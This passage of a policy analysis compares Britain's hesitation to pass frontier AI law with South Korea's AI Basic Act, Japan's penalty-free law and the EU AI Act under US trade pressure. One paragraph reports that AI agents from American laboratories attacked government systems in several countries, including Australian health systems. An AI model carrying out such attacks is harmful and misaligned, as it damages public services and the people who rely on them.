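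Some ministers may simply have believed in light regulation. This would explain the AI Growth Lab, Narayan's comparison with the internet, and his preference for using existing laws. It also fits the decision to legislate on nudification and cyber incidents, where ministers could point to harm that had already occurred. Kyle, who had championed binding rules, left the technology brief in September 2025. But belief and convenience are hard to separate, because a minister surrounded by companies that promise investment and share their models may sincerely come to think that cooperation works best.

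Of these explanations, a preference for light regulation best fits the whole period after the deal. Copyright also helps explain events until March 2026, as does the change of government from July. Investment and American pressure could have strengthened that preference without being decisive. If either had been decisive, ministers would probably not have proposed powers over American developers in the same month that Microsoft left Loughton and while Trump was still demanding an end to the digital tax.

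### Public concern and the cost of not acting

Most of the pressure on ministers had favoured delay, but in autumn 2026 pressure to legislate grew. AI agents from American laboratories had reportedly attacked government computer systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned over what he saw as AI companies' failure to act responsibly, and Breese credits his resignation with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention. Some campaigners wanted ministers to go well beyond testing and prohibit superintelligence.

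Narayan added to the pressure by warning that a major attack on Britain, similar to the one on Australian health systems, was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). After this warning, ministers could not easily claim that an attack had surprised them.

In the earlier invented example, a minister who passed a frontier law risked unfair blame for a cancelled data centre. Ministers who don't legislate run a similar risk, because after a serious AI incident opponents could blame the missing law even if a test would not have found the fault. If ministers thought there was a 35% chance of losing a large project and a 60% chance of a serious incident before the election, legislating might be the safer political choice.

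The October clause fits that calculation because it lets ministers show they acted without committing them to test every frontier model. Public concern had not pushed ministers further by 6 December, when Reynolds rejected compulsory testing eight weeks after Narayan's warning.

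## How AI law fared in other partners of the United States

Britain was the first of three countries to sign a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in autumn 2025. Japan and South Korea signed theirs in late October, and both already had AI laws. South Korea's law, the AI Basic Act, places duties on developers of very large models and took effect in January 2026, less than three months after the deal. A government can therefore sign such a deal and still bring binding AI rules into force, although South Korea postponed nearly all fines for at least a year.

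### The wording on AI policy

AIP (2025), which covers American science policy, described the two Asian deals as very similar to the British one. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) gives the full text of the Japanese deal, and the British phrases below are from the memorandum that the White House published. New Kerala quoted the South Korean deal's phrases on policy and exports. The phrase on burdens comes from the White House's announcement of both Asian deals, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025).

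| Subject | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" | "Advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" | "developing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" |
| AI exports | "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" | "full stack of Japanese and U.S. AI infrastructure, hardware, models" | "promoting the export of trusted AI technology stacks" |
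| Rules for companies | Nothing further on AI | "harmonizing practices as applicable to encourage interoperability" | "reduce operational burdens for technology companies and digital application platforms" |

The wording on AI policy is almost the same in all three memoranda, although the countries' laws were very different. Britain had no frontier AI law, Japan had an AI law without penalties, and South Korea was about to bring in duties backed by fines. If "pro-innovation" had meant having no binding rules, South Korea would have contradicted its own memorandum within three months.

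The Asian deals went further than the British one on regulation. The White House announced that they would "align regulatory and standards approaches", and one aim of the Japanese memorandum is to harmonise practices under the two countries' AI guidelines. But the words "as applicable" leave each government free to decide how far to go, and the Japanese text creates no legal obligations.

The Japanese memorandum also took effect on signature, whereas the British one depends on progress with tariffs. South Korea's deal moved ahead in February 2026, when its science minister and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed to launch a working group to carry it out (Asia Business Daily, 2026). South Korea's AI Basic Act had by then been in force for four weeks. The United States was willing to proceed with a country that had just introduced binding AI rules while its deal with Britain,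 which had none, was still suspended.

### What South Korea requires of developers

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office. Most of the act concerns support for the AI industry, warnings to users that they are dealing with AI, and safeguards for "high-impact" uses that could affect safety or rights. A separate part covers the largest models. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US Commerce Department guide for American companies, lists three criteria for that part: more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

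A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the threshold applies to the total number used to train a model. A developer with 100,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ in about 29 days. Few companies have that much hardware, so this part of the law is about as narrow as the bill Peter Kyle promised in 2024.

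A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce a model's risks throughout its life, and have a system for managing safety incidents. It must also send the results to the government, according to Baker Botts' account of the draft rules, *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The developer assesses its own model, so the duty is closer to what Kyle proposed in opposition than to his later bill.

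South Korea's AI law applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market. A company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in yearly revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily Korean users. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that both companies would have to do so.

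South Korea's AI law bears on Jonathan Reynolds's argument that Britain could not pass a frontier law alone. South Korea has about 52 million people, about 18 million fewer than Britain, and it imposed legal obligations on American developers without waiting for an international agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations* (2026), a September briefing for the US Congress, lists many disputes over Korean digital rules but no case of a developer withholding a model because of the AI law.

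However, developers had little reason to withhold models, because the fines for breaking the law are so small. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports that the government generally orders a company to correct a breach and fines it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). A foreign company needs a representative once its AI revenue reaches 10 billion won, and the maximum fine is 0.3% of that amount. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an assessment for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, compares this with the EU's maximum of €35 million, roughly 2,000 times as much, and recommends raising the Korean fines.

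### Why South Korea deferred the fines

American companies had asked for a delay to Korea's AI Act before the deal. On 19 August 2025, shortly before President Lee Jae Myung met Trump, six business groups wrote to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Asia Business Daily's *Six Organizations Including CCIA Send Letter to US Secretary of Commerce*. In the letter, CCIA's *Korea Digital Trade Multi association Letter to Sec. Lutnick* (2025), the groups sought a Korean commitment "to delay the implementation or enforcement of the AI Act" and more consultation with American companies. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also criticised British regulators when Washington suspended the British deal.

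On 17 September the Korean science ministry announced that it would defer fines for at least a year. This was four weeks after the letter and six weeks before South Korea signed its deal, so the signing cannot have caused the deferral. The wider trade talks might have contributed, but Korean companies had been asking for more time since early 2025, and one lawmaker had proposed postponing the law until 2029. Lee attributed the grace period to these requests and to the EU's difficulty keeping to its own timetable. In a December 2025 survey, 98% of 101 Korean start-ups did not feel ready to comply.

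The ministry did not give the American groups everything they wanted. CCIA renewed its objections in October, when its *CCIA Views on Proposed Enforcement Decree for South Korea’s AI Law* (CCIA, 2025) criticised the draft rules on transparency, impact assessments and the definition of high-impact AI. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that in December the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves and kept the rules largely as drafted. The law took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

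How much a duty matters without a fine is debatable. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents in which the ministry sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry also defers most investigations during the grace period, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. But companies must still comply, and the ministry can begin enforcement without a new law from the National Assembly. British ministers cannot do the same, because Parliament has passed no equivalent law.

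### American pressure after the deal

American officials put heavy pressure on South Korea in 2026, but mostly over rules other than its AI law. In March the US trade representative reported that Seoul had pledged not to discriminate against American companies in its digital laws, according to Asia Business Daily's *USTR* (2026). The office published its yearly list of trade barriers at the end of that month. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), the new complaints included a tender for AI chips and cloud services that only Korean companies could enter, while older ones included limits on exporting map data and a requirement for Korean encryption methods. Neither that summary nor the Congressional Research Service's briefing mentions the AI Basic Act.

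In April Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said he was willing to use trade measures to get results on digital issues from the EU, Australia and South Korea (Asia Business Daily, *U.S. Trade Representative*, 2026). In July the Korean trade minister went to Washington and assured members of Congress, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business that Korean digital policy did not single out any country (박, *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'*, 2026).

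The Commerce Department treated South Korea's AI law as an ordinary requirement of doing business there. In its guide, the department advises American companies to prepare notices in Korean, document their risk management and check their obligations before launching a product. It describes the law as flexible and South Korea as still attractive, partly because of the transition period. American officials might be more concerned about a law with large fines.

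Seoul can also plausibly deny discriminating against foreign companies, because most of the AI Basic Act applies to Korean companies too. Britain would find it harder to defend a frontier AI law this way.

### The direction of investment

South Korea is a better test of trade pressure than of the fear of losing investment, because most of the investment in its agreement goes from South Korea to the United States. It promised to invest $350 billion there, including $150 billion in shipbuilding, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025). In return, Washington lowered tariffs on Korean cars and other goods to 15%. Seoul's concern was its exporters, whereas British ministers also had to worry about losing American data centres.

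Foreign companies pledged $6 billion to South Korea that October, according to BowerGroupAsia's *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, with a large part coming from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The total is about a seventh of the £31 billion announced for Britain. The companies made these pledges ten months after South Korea passed its AI law, so the law did not deter them.

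A year later, AWS praised South Korea's AI Basic Act as a reference for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). The report stressed Seoul's emphasis on guidance over punishment in the first year. AWS's praise is better evidence than OpenAI's and Anthropic's public appeals for regulation because AWS had a large local investment at stake, although nobody was enforcing the law yet.

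### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law sets up a national AI plan and a headquarters led by the prime minister. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Officials can look into harmful uses of AI and offer guidance, but they cannot fine a company for ignoring that guidance.

Japan had chosen this approach before it agreed tariffs with Washington in July 2025 or signed the technology deal in October. Ministers had long relied on voluntary guidelines and wanted Japanese businesses to use more AI when they sent the bill to parliament in February. The deal therefore cannot explain why the bill contained no penalties. Like Britain's government, Japan's already favoured light regulation and signed an agreement that suited it.

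The case shows that governments have options between strict duties and no AI law at all. A British government worried about American reactions could have put AISI on a statutory footing first and left penalties for later, much as its January 2025 reply to MPs suggested, but it did not take even that first step.

### The EU

The EU is the strongest case of binding rules surviving American pressure, though its larger market gives it more bargaining power than Britain has. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for breaches of these duties.

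Those duties began the same month the EU and the United States published a joint trade statement. Under the statement, Europeans were expected to invest an additional $600 billion in the United States by 2028 and spend at least $40 billion on American AI chips. As with South Korea, the promised investment was going into the United States, so the EU had no comparable American pledge to lose. The two sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the statement did not name the AI Act.

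In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying a different part of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would apply to most uses by December 2027 at the latest, instead of August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but it also wanted to simplify regulation and make European businesses more competitive. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

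American pressure may have made the delay easier to propose, since Washington had been attacking EU technology rules all year. But the Commission kept the duties on frontier developers, most of which are American, and sought to postpone rules that affect many European businesses. If the delay had been mainly a concession to Washington, the Commission would probably have postponed the frontier duties and kept the other rules on schedule.

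### Keeping a law and starting one

All of these laws predate the deals and the trade statement. South Korea and the EU kept binding rules while negotiating with Washington, but neither had to pass a new frontier law afterwards. Britain would have to pass one, which is harder under American pressure than keeping an existing law. The cases are too few, and the economies and political systems too different, to show how a British bill would have fared.

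South Korea became more cautious about new AI laws. In November 2026 its national AI committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties before adding to them, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The stated reason was domestic, as members of the National Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. The committee still favoured quick legislation if AI misuse threatened lives or basic rights and existing law could not deal with it. British ministers took a similar approach to nudification tools and cyber incidents.

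American industry was also watching for new rules. On 2 November CCIA sent the US trade representative a *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation*.

The Korean grace period is due to end in January 2027, when fines could begin. On 8 December 2026 the country's main employers' federation asked the government to extend it, arguing that officials had still not settled the detailed standards (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). If ministers agree, pressure from Korean companies will be at least as likely a reason as pressure from Washington.
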